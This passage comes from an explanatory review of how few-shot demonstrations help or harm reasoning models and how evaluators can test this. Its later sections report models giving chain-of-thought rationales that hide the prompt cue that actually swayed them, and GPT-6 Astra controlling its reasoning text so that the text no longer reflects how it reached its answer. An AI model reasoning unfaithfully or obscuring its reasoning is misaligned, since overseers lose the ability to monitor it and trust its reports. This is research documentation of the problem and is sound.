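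### Copying the wrong thing and missing the right one

Wang, Liang and colleagues describe two ways in which the demonstrations misled the models. In one, which they call semantic misleading, a question resembles the demonstration on the surface, and the model treats it as the same problem. For example, one AIME question was about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The demonstration also used the digits 1 to 8, but the goal was to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model reused this split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

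The model's claim that both sums must be 18 is true, although the researchers present it as a misapplied shortcut. All eight digits add up to 36. For a number to be divisible by 11, the two sums of alternate digits must differ by a multiple of 11, and because they add up to an even number, the difference must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, which is impossible because even the four smallest digits add up to 10. The model may have reached the claim by copying, but its mistake must lie elsewhere, perhaps in ignoring that the last digit has to be even.

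Their chemistry example is clearer. The demonstration followed a chain of reactions from an alkene to a carboxylic acid. The new question also had a chain of unknown compounds, labelled with letters, but the solver had to identify them from measurements such as infrared spectra. The model instead reasoned from typical reactions and decided that compound A must be an alkyl halide, even though the infrared data showed a carbonyl group, which rules this out.

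In strategy transfer failure, the demonstration contains a useful method and the model doesn't apply it, as in the seating problem described earlier. Another case concerns how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. The demonstration had three steps:

1. Calculate the particle's lifetime at rest, τ = ħ/Γ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and Γ is the decay width.
2. Multiply by γ = E/m, the particle's energy divided by its mass (in units where the speed of light is 1), because a fast particle lives longer as seen from the laboratory. This γ has nothing to do with the one in the log-odds formula.
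3. Multiply by the particle's speed to get the distance.

The new question needed exactly these steps. The model left out step 2, so its answer was too small by a factor of γ. For a particle with γ = 10, the answer would be a tenth of the true distance.

These cases show that both failures occur, but Wang, Liang and colleagues don't report how often. A reasoning model can also skip a step when the prompt has no demonstration, so some of these errors might have happened anyway.

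### Removing the demonstration before the answer

Wang, Liang and colleagues base a simple test on the factorisation that Yang and colleagues use. The model first writes its reasoning with the demonstration in the prompt. The researchers then remove the demonstration, and the model answers from the question and its reasoning. In the notation used earlier, this changes the last factor from P(a | X, q, r) to P(a | q, r).

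This two-step method did better than an ordinary prompt with one demonstration, but worse than a prompt with none. Some of the harm must therefore have come from the answer step. The remaining loss probably came from the reasoning, which the model still wrote with the demonstration in the prompt.

Their fuller procedure, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the demonstration's solution away from the reasoning as well:

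1. The model compares the two questions without solving the new one. It might note that both involve remainders but only the new one has a condition about even numbers.
2. The model reads the demonstration's solution together with this comparison and lists the strategies that should carry over.
3. The model solves the new question with the list in the prompt and the demonstration's solution removed.

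An extended version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests a correction to its reasoning, checks the suggestion and revises. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 in percent. The last two columns show a simpler way to use extra computation, in which the model solves each problem 3 or 32 times without demonstrations and its most common answer is used.

| Model | No demonstration | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
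|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.7 |

On GPQA, I2S raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points and I2S+ by 3.4 to 3.9. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME with I2S, while the reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points.

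It's hard to tell how much of this comes from the demonstrations. I2S processes each question three times, and it beat a vote of three by only 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, or two to four correct answers out of 150 attempts. A vote of 32, which uses roughly as much compute as I2S+, did slightly better than I2S+ for all three models. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% when asked to criticise and revise its own solution, which was higher than its score with plain I2S. A version of I2S with an unrelated demonstration would have shown whether the demonstration's content mattered.

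### Large gains from a low starting point

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion with many of the same models. They tested five R1 distillations and two other reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems, with up to five short worked solutions as demonstrations. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2024, which also has 30 problems.

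| Model | No demonstrations | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6.7 | 36.7 | 33.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.0 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.7 | – | 23.3 |

Ge and colleagues attribute the gains to less overthinking. With five demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model's average use of phrases such as "wait" or "let me double-check" fell from 414 to about 2.6 times per AIME problem. In one of their examples, this model had to find a set of numbers whose sum is 55. Without demonstrations, it reached 55, changed its answer to 2024, changed it back and kept checking, using 1,088 tokens of reasoning in total. With demonstrations, it reached 55 in 420 tokens.

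However, the models were performing poorly to begin with. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 6.7% in these tests, but 42% when Wang, Liang and colleagues tested it on the following year's exam. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 6.7% and 50%. Ge and colleagues put each problem between the bare words "Question:" and "Answer:", and always took the most probable next token. On the MATH problems, many responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, as if the model had been asked only for an answer. Hundreds of "waits" on one AIME problem suggest that the model was sometimes stuck in a loop. Under these conditions, a demonstration may help mainly by getting the model to reason normally.

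The prompts for the Llama-based distillation used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead. Five demonstrations lowered its accuracy from 36.7% to 23.3% on AIME and from 78.2% to 69.1% on GSM8K, but raised it from 65.6% to 87.5% on a set of SAT problems. Among the R1 distillations, it had the highest AIME score without demonstrations and was the only one whose AIME score fell with them. The wording of the prompt probably explains this, but that isn't proven because the models differ in other ways too.

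Ge and colleagues also conclude that a single demonstration works best. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 56.7% with one demonstration to 30.0% with three, then rose to 43.3% with four. On 30 problems, the difference between one demonstration and five is only four correct answers, which the choice of demonstration could easily explain.

### From 16 to 128 demonstrations

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested much longer prompts, with 16 to 128 reasoned demonstrations. Models not trained to reason often got worse as demonstrations were added, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and the full 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, tended to improve. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.2 on two parts of MATH and on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels.

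| Model | Task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| | DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

On geometry, Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 points between 16 and 128 demonstrations and wrote 24% fewer thinking tokens. The whole gain came between 64 and 128 demonstrations. GPT-5.2 didn't improve on geometry, but gained 5.2 points on DetectiveQA, where Qwen3-14B got worse. The comparison starts at 16 demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether any of these prompts beat a prompt without demonstrations.

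Reasoning during the response seems to help a model use the demonstrations. With 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-14B scored 73.1% on geometry with its thinking mode on and 65.8% with it off. But thinking usually helps on geometry anyway, so the same comparison without demonstrations would be needed to show whether it helps the model use them.

To test whether the models learned procedures, Chung and colleagues replaced every rationale with the one from the first demonstration and kept the questions and final answers. This made almost every rationale irrelevant to its question, in the sense used in the 2022 ablation study.

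| Model | Rationales | 16 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| | Same one repeated | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| | Same one repeated | 67.0 | 70.6 |

They read the losses at 128 demonstrations as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures, but the losses are small, at 1.3 and 2.5 points. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B gained 8.1 points with the repeated rationale and 9.4 with correct ones, so most of its improvement didn't depend on matching each problem with its own solution. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its improvement with the repeated rationale.

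### Which demonstrations help, and in what order

Chung and colleagues also compared demonstrations whose questions were most similar to the test question with those whose questions were least similar. Similar demonstrations worked better when models sorted bank customers' messages by topic. On mathematics and DetectiveQA, similar demonstrations worked worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, on average across five models.

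One geometry problem shows why. A right triangle has shorter sides of 60 and 80, and a line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees, splitting it into two pieces. The task is to find the length of one piece. The longest side is 100, and similar triangles give 80 × 80 / 100 = 64. The search returned a problem that also had a diagram of right triangles, but they all had angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, so its solution halved one side after another, which doesn't work in the new triangle. This is much like the semantic misleading that Wang, Liang and colleagues describe, and their search also selected for similar questions.

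A model's own solutions again made better demonstrations than the dataset's. Qwen3-14B averaged 94.4% with its own solutions to 128 number theory problems and 91.2% with the dataset's. With 16 geometry demonstrations, even Llama 3.1 8B's own wrong solutions worked better than correct ones from the dataset, scoring 35.6% compared with 23.6%. Solutions from a stronger model gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B did better with Qwen3-14B's solutions than with its own at 16 and 32 demonstrations, but worse at 64 and 128. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model learns best from reasoning that is easy for it to follow.

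In their main experiment, they shuffled each set of demonstrations five times and measured how much accuracy varied with the order. As the number of demonstrations grew, this variation increased on reasoning tasks and stayed low on classification. A repeat with new demonstrations only partly supports this. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B but went from 0.9 to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B.

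They explain the effect of order by how abruptly the subject changes. An embedding model turns each demonstration into a point e, a long list of numbers that represents its content. At each demonstration, the path through these points turns by an angle

θᵢ = arccos[(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖)]

An angle of 0 degrees means the sequence continues in the same direction, and 180 degrees means it doubles back. Among random orders of 128 demonstrations, those with smaller angles tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.55 in magnitude. Chung and colleagues then wrote a program that looks for an order with short distances and small angles. It raised GPT-5.2's geometry accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 demonstrations, but only from 75.8% to 76.0% with 128.

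As a control, they kept related demonstrations together but made the turns sharp. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 72.7% on geometry in this order and 80.4% in a smooth one. With 128, it scored 74.5% and 75.1%. So the order mattered less in the longer prompt here, which doesn't fit the claim that its importance grows with the number of demonstrations.

### Why the three studies disagree

| | Wang, Liang and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
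|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Up to 32B | 1.5B to 32B | 8B to 685B, and GPT-5.2 |
| Demonstrations | R1's full reasoning, thousands of tokens each | Short worked solutions | The dataset's solutions, or the models' own |
| Selection | Most similar questions | Chosen by the researchers | Unselected, with separate tests of similarity |
| Number | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 16 to 128 |
| Compared with | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, often with very low accuracy | 16 demonstrations |
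| Main result | Accuracy falls | Accuracy mostly rises | Accuracy often rises |

Differences in baseline accuracy probably explain most of the conflict between the results of Wang, Liang and colleagues and those of Ge and colleagues. A demonstration can help a model that has failed to start reasoning much more than one that already solves 40% of the problems. Demonstration length could also contribute, since a full R1 trace takes up far more of the prompt and contains many more steps to copy.

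Chung and colleagues answer a different question from Wang, Liang and colleagues, so both sets of results could be right. A model could lose accuracy with the first few demonstrations, recover some of it by the 128th and still do worse than with none. Both groups also agree that similar questions make risky demonstrations. Model size is a weaker explanation for the difference in results, because Qwen3-8B improved with more demonstrations in one study, while a 32-billion-parameter model got worse in the other.

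To settle this, researchers would need to start from a prompt with which the model reasons normally, include a condition with no demonstrations, and vary the length, similarity and number of demonstrations one at a time.

### Tests on models from 2026

Results from late 2026 suggest that demonstrations can still both help and harm newer models. According to *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), demonstrations can cause errors by lengthening the prompt, which impairs reasoning, and by distracting the model from the question it was asked. As more demonstrations were added, accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below its level without any. The proposed remedy, like Insight-to-Solve, keeps knowledge drawn from the demonstrations in the prompt but leaves out the demonstrations themselves.

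Whether demonstrations help or hurt may depend on the difficulty of the problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which introduces a new base model (a model before instruction training), reports that longer reasoning in the demonstrations generally raised scores on a 500-problem selection from MATH. On harder problems, demonstrations could limit how long the models reasoned, so the developers used zero-shot prompts for those. Ge and colleagues also saw models imitate the length of short examples, which hurts on problems that need a long search but not on easy ones.

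The effect of demonstrations also depends on the subject of the text. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) compares 12 models on two text tasks and reports that demonstrations raised scores by an average of 23.9 points on news but only 3.4 on legal text. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with demonstrations on both tasks.

The clearest gains in recent closed models come from a task with an unfamiliar rule. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the prompt gives a sequence of moves between fruit names on a hidden map, and the model has to work out which fruit lies two steps to the right. GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus all benefited substantially from demonstrations, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored above 80% with 32 of them. Shuffling the moves clearly lowered the scores, so the models were using the map and not just ruling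 out options. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to low and allowed only 16 tokens per answer, so they didn't test whether these models still need demonstrations when they can reason at length.

None of these experiments tests whether a demonstration with worked reasoning can override a wrong default in a frontier reasoning model. The closest evidence comes from the peacock experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues, where a thinking mode did not consistently help. A stronger test would give a current reasoning model problems that look familiar but need a different method, such as the altered calculations in environmental science, and compare its answers with and without a demonstration of that method.

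## What an answer obtained with demonstrations shows about the model

If accuracy on that test rises when the prompt contains a demonstration, the model may have learned the method from the example, or it may have known the method and not used it. It may also have solved the problems from the start but lost marks for the way it wrote its answers. These possibilities lead to different estimates of what the model can do and how it reasons by default.

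### Four explanations of a gain

The simplest explanation for a higher score with demonstrations is output format. Demonstrations show the model where to put the answer and how to write it, so a scoring script that misreads free-form responses will recognize more of the correct ones. On GSM8K, most of the apparent benefit for strong models disappeared once researchers corrected such a script. When format explains the gain, the model's reasoning has not changed, so the evaluator should fix the scoring and use the zero-shot result to estimate both ability and default reasoning.

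A demonstration can also identify the task. A model that can name both capitals and largest cities still has to infer which one the user wants. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues, in which random labels in the demonstrations did little harm to performance on several classification tasks. Tong and colleagues take this result as a sign that models retrieve a task they have already learned instead of learning it from the individual examples. If so, the score with demonstrations is the fairer estimate of ability, because the model is attempting the intended task. The zero-shot answers show how the model interprets the request without clarification.

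Sometimes a demonstration supplies the method for solving the problem. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models had to find hypotheses that explain observations about a tree of categories, after seeing eight demonstrations with step-by-step proofs. Demonstrations with as many levels as the test problem improved accuracy on trees of three and four levels. Demonstrations with one level and a single hypothesis brought no significant improvement, although they also contained proofs. The matched demonstrations were only slightly more helpful overall, so this is modest evidence that the particular procedure mattered. A score obtained this way shows what a user who has such a demonstration could achieve, but not whether the model would find the method alone.

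Finally, the model may have had the ability all along without using it. In the peacock experiments, Wang and colleagues found that many correct leg counts had a probability near zero without demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations the probability rose sharply, while on ordinary images it hardly changed. The demonstrations are very unlikely to have taught the model to count to three, so the zero-shot score accurately reflects its default behavior but underestimates its ability. Sampling many zero-shot responses wouldn't fix the estimate, because an answer with a probability near zero would rarely appear. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could do something harmful therefore needs demonstrations or some other form of elicitation.

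Demonstrations vary in how much of the solution they give away, so it is hard to tell whether they supplied the method or the model could already use it. One check is to replace the worked steps with a sentence that names the method, such as "add in base nine". If accuracy rises just as much, the model could already carry out the method. Another check is to use problems that need the method in a changed form, like the seating problem in which the model had to list triples instead of pairs.

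*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* reports that proprietary models gained less from demonstrations than open ones, as one would expect if stronger models need less help. But the size of the gain doesn't show what kind of help a model needed. A weak model may need help with the format, the task or the method, and any of these would produce a larger gain.

### Control prompts

An evaluator can narrow down the explanations by asking the same questions with several prompts and scoring every response in the same way.

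| Prompt | What it contains | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot with a format instruction | The question and an exact description of the form of the answer | Performance once the format is clear |
| Answer-only | Solved questions without rationales | The effect of seeing the task and its answers |
| Reasoned | The same questions and answers, with rationales | The joint effect of the rationales and of the steps the model then writes |
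| Scrambled rationales | The same questions and answers, with rationales swapped or sentences shuffled | Whether the content of the rationales matters |
| Demonstrations pointing the other way | Examples that consistently use a different method and give its answers | Whether the model follows the examples or its own default |
| Several orders | Each set of demonstrations, shuffled | How far a result depends on one arrangement |

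Swapping rationales between demonstrations leaves each one coherent, so it may still show the procedure. In base-nine addition, the swap lowered GPT-3.5's score by less than a point. Shuffling the sentences within a rationale destroys its order, and models tend to copy the disorder. Using both kinds of scrambling helps distinguish errors caused by lost information from errors caused by copying a bad example.

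Demonstrations with random answers are a poor substitute for demonstrations of an alternative method, because random answers give the model no other rule to follow. The test questions should be ones on which the alternative method and the model's usual method give different answers, and the evaluator should count how often each of those answers appears. Accuracy alone would not separate answers produced by the alternative method from ordinary mistakes.

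### A worked case

The accuracies below are invented, and each comes from 200 questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot with a format instruction | 40% |
| Answer-only demonstrations | 55% |
| Reasoned demonstrations | 72% |
| Reasoned demonstrations with scrambled rationales | 58% |

Rationales can't explain the 15-point difference between 40% and 55%, since neither prompt contains any. The examples probably help the model identify the task, but they may also clarify the format further or let the model infer a rule from the answers.

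Adding rationales to the demonstrations raises the score another 17 points, but the model also starts writing out its own reasoning, so either or both could account for the gain. A zero-shot prompt that asks for steps would help separate the two effects. If it scored 65%, writing steps would explain most of the rise from 40% to 72%, and the reasoned demonstrations would add only 7 points. If it scored 45%, they would add 27.

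The model usually writes steps with scrambled rationales too, so the 14-point gap between 58% and 72% is the best available estimate of what the content of the rationales contributes. But the gap is between good rationales and bad ones, and bad ones can lower accuracy. If writing steps would raise accuracy from 55% to 65%, and the incoherent examples then lowered it to 58%, half of the 14 points would be damage from the scrambling. If the scrambling leaves the procedure visible, as in base nine, 14 points is too low an estimate.

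The difference between 55% and 58% is too small to interpret. For two independent accuracies p₁ and p₂, each from n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With n = 200, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points for this pair and about 9 points for 58% and 72%, so the 14-point effect could be anywhere from 5 to 23 points. Because every prompt uses the same questions, the evaluator can also compare results question by question, which usually gives a narrower range.

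Chung and colleagues' experiments with shuffled demonstrations are a reason to check the order too. Suppose five orders of the reasoned demonstrations score 66%, 70%, 72%, 75% and 77%. The average is 72%, and even the worst order beats the scrambled prompt's 58%. But the scrambled prompt should be tested in the same five orders, because its single score might be unlucky.

None of this shows whether the model uses the demonstrated method. To test that, the evaluator needs the demonstrations that use the rival method. If accuracy drops to 30% and most of the wrong answers match the rival method's, the model is following the examples. If accuracy stays near 72%, the model is probably using its own method, and the rationales help in some other way, perhaps by getting it to work in smaller steps. Even a clear drop doesn't show whether the model learned the demonstrated method from the prompt or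 already knew it.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Demonstrations can affect the answer directly, as they seemed to on the coin task, so a gain from intact rationales doesn't prove that the model's own steps lead to its answers. Removing the demonstration before the model answers, as Wang and colleagues did in *From Harm to Help*, prevents this direct effect but doesn't show how much the answer depends on the rationale.

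One approach is to check whether flawed rationales and flawed answers occur together. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested five open models with up to 8 billion parameters on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each rationale was biased, and an answer counted as biased if it was wrong. The correlation between biased rationales and biased answers stayed below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. They conclude that biased answers don't always come with biased thoughts.

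That conclusion is reasonable, but it would be too strong to call the relationship weak everywhere. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, the correlations ran from about 0.30 to 0.56 in all five models. Correlations between yes-or-no labels also have a ceiling when one label is more common than the other. Suppose 10% of rationales are biased and 30% of answers are wrong. Even if every biased rationale leads to a wrong answer, the correlation is only

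(0.10 − 0.10 × 0.30) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.51

Some wrong answers are unrelated to stereotypes, such as "unknown" when the text gives the answer. These lower the correlation further.

Rajwal and colleagues got more direct evidence by putting rationales into the prompt. A model's own biased rationales made its answers worse, and its own unbiased ones generally made them better. Unbiased rationales from a different model helped less. So the text influences the answer, though a biased answer can arise without a biased rationale.

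A rationale can influence a model's answer and still misrepresent what led the model to write it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, measured this in GPT-3.5-Turbo. They chose a wrong answer, built a prompt that pushed the model towards it, and recorded how much more often the model gave that answer than with a neutral prompt. Three of their nine methods of biasing the model used misleading few-shot prompts. The table gives the increase in percentage points for the original model and two fine-tuned versions.

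| Misleading few-shot prompt | Original | Consistency training | Control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example with the wrong label, followed by the same question | 36 | 10 | 28 |
| A black square beside the right option in each example, and beside a wrong one in the final question | 52 | 21 | 34 |
| Bets whose outcomes match their expected value, followed by one whose outcome does not | 34 | 25 | 33 |

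The third prompt is a version of Hindsight Neglect, the prize task about David's bet. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which a model had given the answer that a prompt favoured. None of the responses to these three prompts mentioned the pattern that had misled the model. On MMLU, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer. On one question, the model normally argued that oil spills reduce the supply of nutrients, but when the prompt favoured a different option, it argued that oil breaks down and feeds plants.

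Someone who read only the second argument would have no reason to suspect that the prompt had influenced it. An evaluator can detect the influence only by changing the prompt and seeing the answer change with it, which is another reason to include demonstrations that support the opposite answer.

The consistency training in the table took reasoning the model had written without a suggested answer and paired it with prompts in which a user suggested one. The training included no misleading demonstrations, but it still made the model less sensitive to them. Training on the model's ordinary outputs had a smaller effect. How much a demonstration influences a model therefore depends partly on how the developer has trained the model to treat cues in the prompt.

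The problem persists in models newer than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which deliberate changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. In one of the tests, which used health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though.

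### Reasoning inserted into the model's own thinking

When the prompt contains a demonstration, the model still writes its own reasoning. With an open model, researchers can also write part of that reasoning themselves and let the model continue. In the earlier notation, they fix part of r instead of changing X.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Steer Reasoning Direction by Thinking Intervention?*, compared two ways of giving a model an altered fact, either in a prompt with examples or inside the model's thinking. They used questions that require several facts, such as who heads the government of the country where the Volvo 850 comes from. They replaced Sweden with Italy, so the intended answer changed from Ulf Kristersson to Giorgia Meloni. When inserting the fact into the model's thinking, they tried fixed positions, such as after the first sentence, and positions where a relevant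 name appeared. They also tried rewording the fact to sound like the model's own reasoning.

The table gives results in percent. "Examples" is the best result from prompts with 4 to 64 examples. The last two columns measure whether the intermediate steps followed the altered fact.

| Model | Answers, examples | Answers, insertion | Steps, examples | Steps, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6 | 76.0 | 60.4 | 71.2 |
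| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 78.4 | 84.7 | 62.7 | 79.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.5 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 80.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.0 | 79.5 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 67.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.2 | 80.2 | 68.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4 | 82.0 | 68.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.1 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 79.2 |

Insertion clearly gave better answers on the two smallest R1 distillations. On five of the other six models, the two approaches scored within 2 points of each other, and examples scored higher on QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Insertion improved the steps on every model, but part of this gain may be automatic, since the researchers had written the altered fact into the reasoning. Insertion also shortened the reasoning of the R1 distillations by 45% to 64% compared with examples.

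In these results, the model only has to accept a replaced fact and carry it forward. Continuing someone else's solution to a hard problem is more demanding. Li and Goyal (2026) tested this in two ways in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, using 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

One experiment tested whether models could recover from a distraction by interrupting a model's reasoning about a question it could answer with the opening fifth of its reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could solve, the models returned to the original question and answered it correctly an average of 74.9% of the time. Stronger models were not more robust. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the ordinary mathematics benchmarks but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

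One experiment tested whether models could use good guidance. It used problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and started the model's reasoning with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. Ten models failed enough mathematics problems to be tested this way. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. On each model's own set of hard problems, the best result was 35.0%. Coding scores were higher, but the guidance for coding problems often already contained the answer.

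A partial solution inserted into the model's thinking should help at least as much as a demonstration that solves a different question. If such insertions rarely let a model solve problems far beyond its ability, a large gain from a demonstration more likely comes from skills the model already has. The comparison is imperfect because an insertion interrupts the model's thinking without marking where the inserted text ends, whereas a demonstration appears in the prompt as a separate, finished problem. Some failures after an insertion may therefore result from the interruption and not from the difficulty of the method.

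### Instructions about the chain of thought

Evaluators could also tell a model how to reason, but reasoning models have followed such instructions much less reliably than instructions about their output. In *ReasonIF* (2025), six models followed 57.3% of instructions about the response and 15.6% of instructions about the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions such as discussing a genetics problem without the word "chromosome" 5% of the time. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, gives compliance rates from 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but broke it anyway.

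A little training raises these rates. In a note for the evaluation group METR, Nishimura-Gasparian describes fine-tuning four open models on 240 examples each. Each example was the model's own reasoning, edited to follow an instruction such as writing in all capitals. On separate tests, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Nishimura-Gasparian argues that such a small dataset probably brought out a latent ability, which would make this a case of elicitation too.

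A model that often fails to follow instructions about its reasoning may still follow demonstrations. Nishimura-Gasparian points out that a model may be able to control its reasoning in ways that instructions don't bring out. Most of these instructions concern surface features that don't help solve the problem, whereas a demonstration shows the reasoning itself. In the AIME experiments by Ge and colleagues, a few short examples nearly eliminated phrases such as "wait" from a reasoning model's output without any instruction to avoid them. Researchers have begun to combine instructions about the reasoning with in-context examples, but they made other changes at the same time, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed.

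The low rates are also out of date for at least one developer's models. In the September 2026 system card, GPT-6 Astra controlled 60.9% of its chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens as instructed. GPT-5.5 had managed only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Such control may not be entirely new, since *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, reports even more of it in the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The causes of the increase are uncertain. In OpenAI's earlier study, reinforcement learning cut one open model's control to less than a tenth, but Astra's control increased during such training. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase control.

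Greater control over the chain of thought makes it weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer. Told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then correctly named the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", an answer the written text can't have produced. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires written steps, so the problem seems limited to questions it can answer without them. But the set of such questions is growing. The system card reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, and Pachocki and colleagues found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text.
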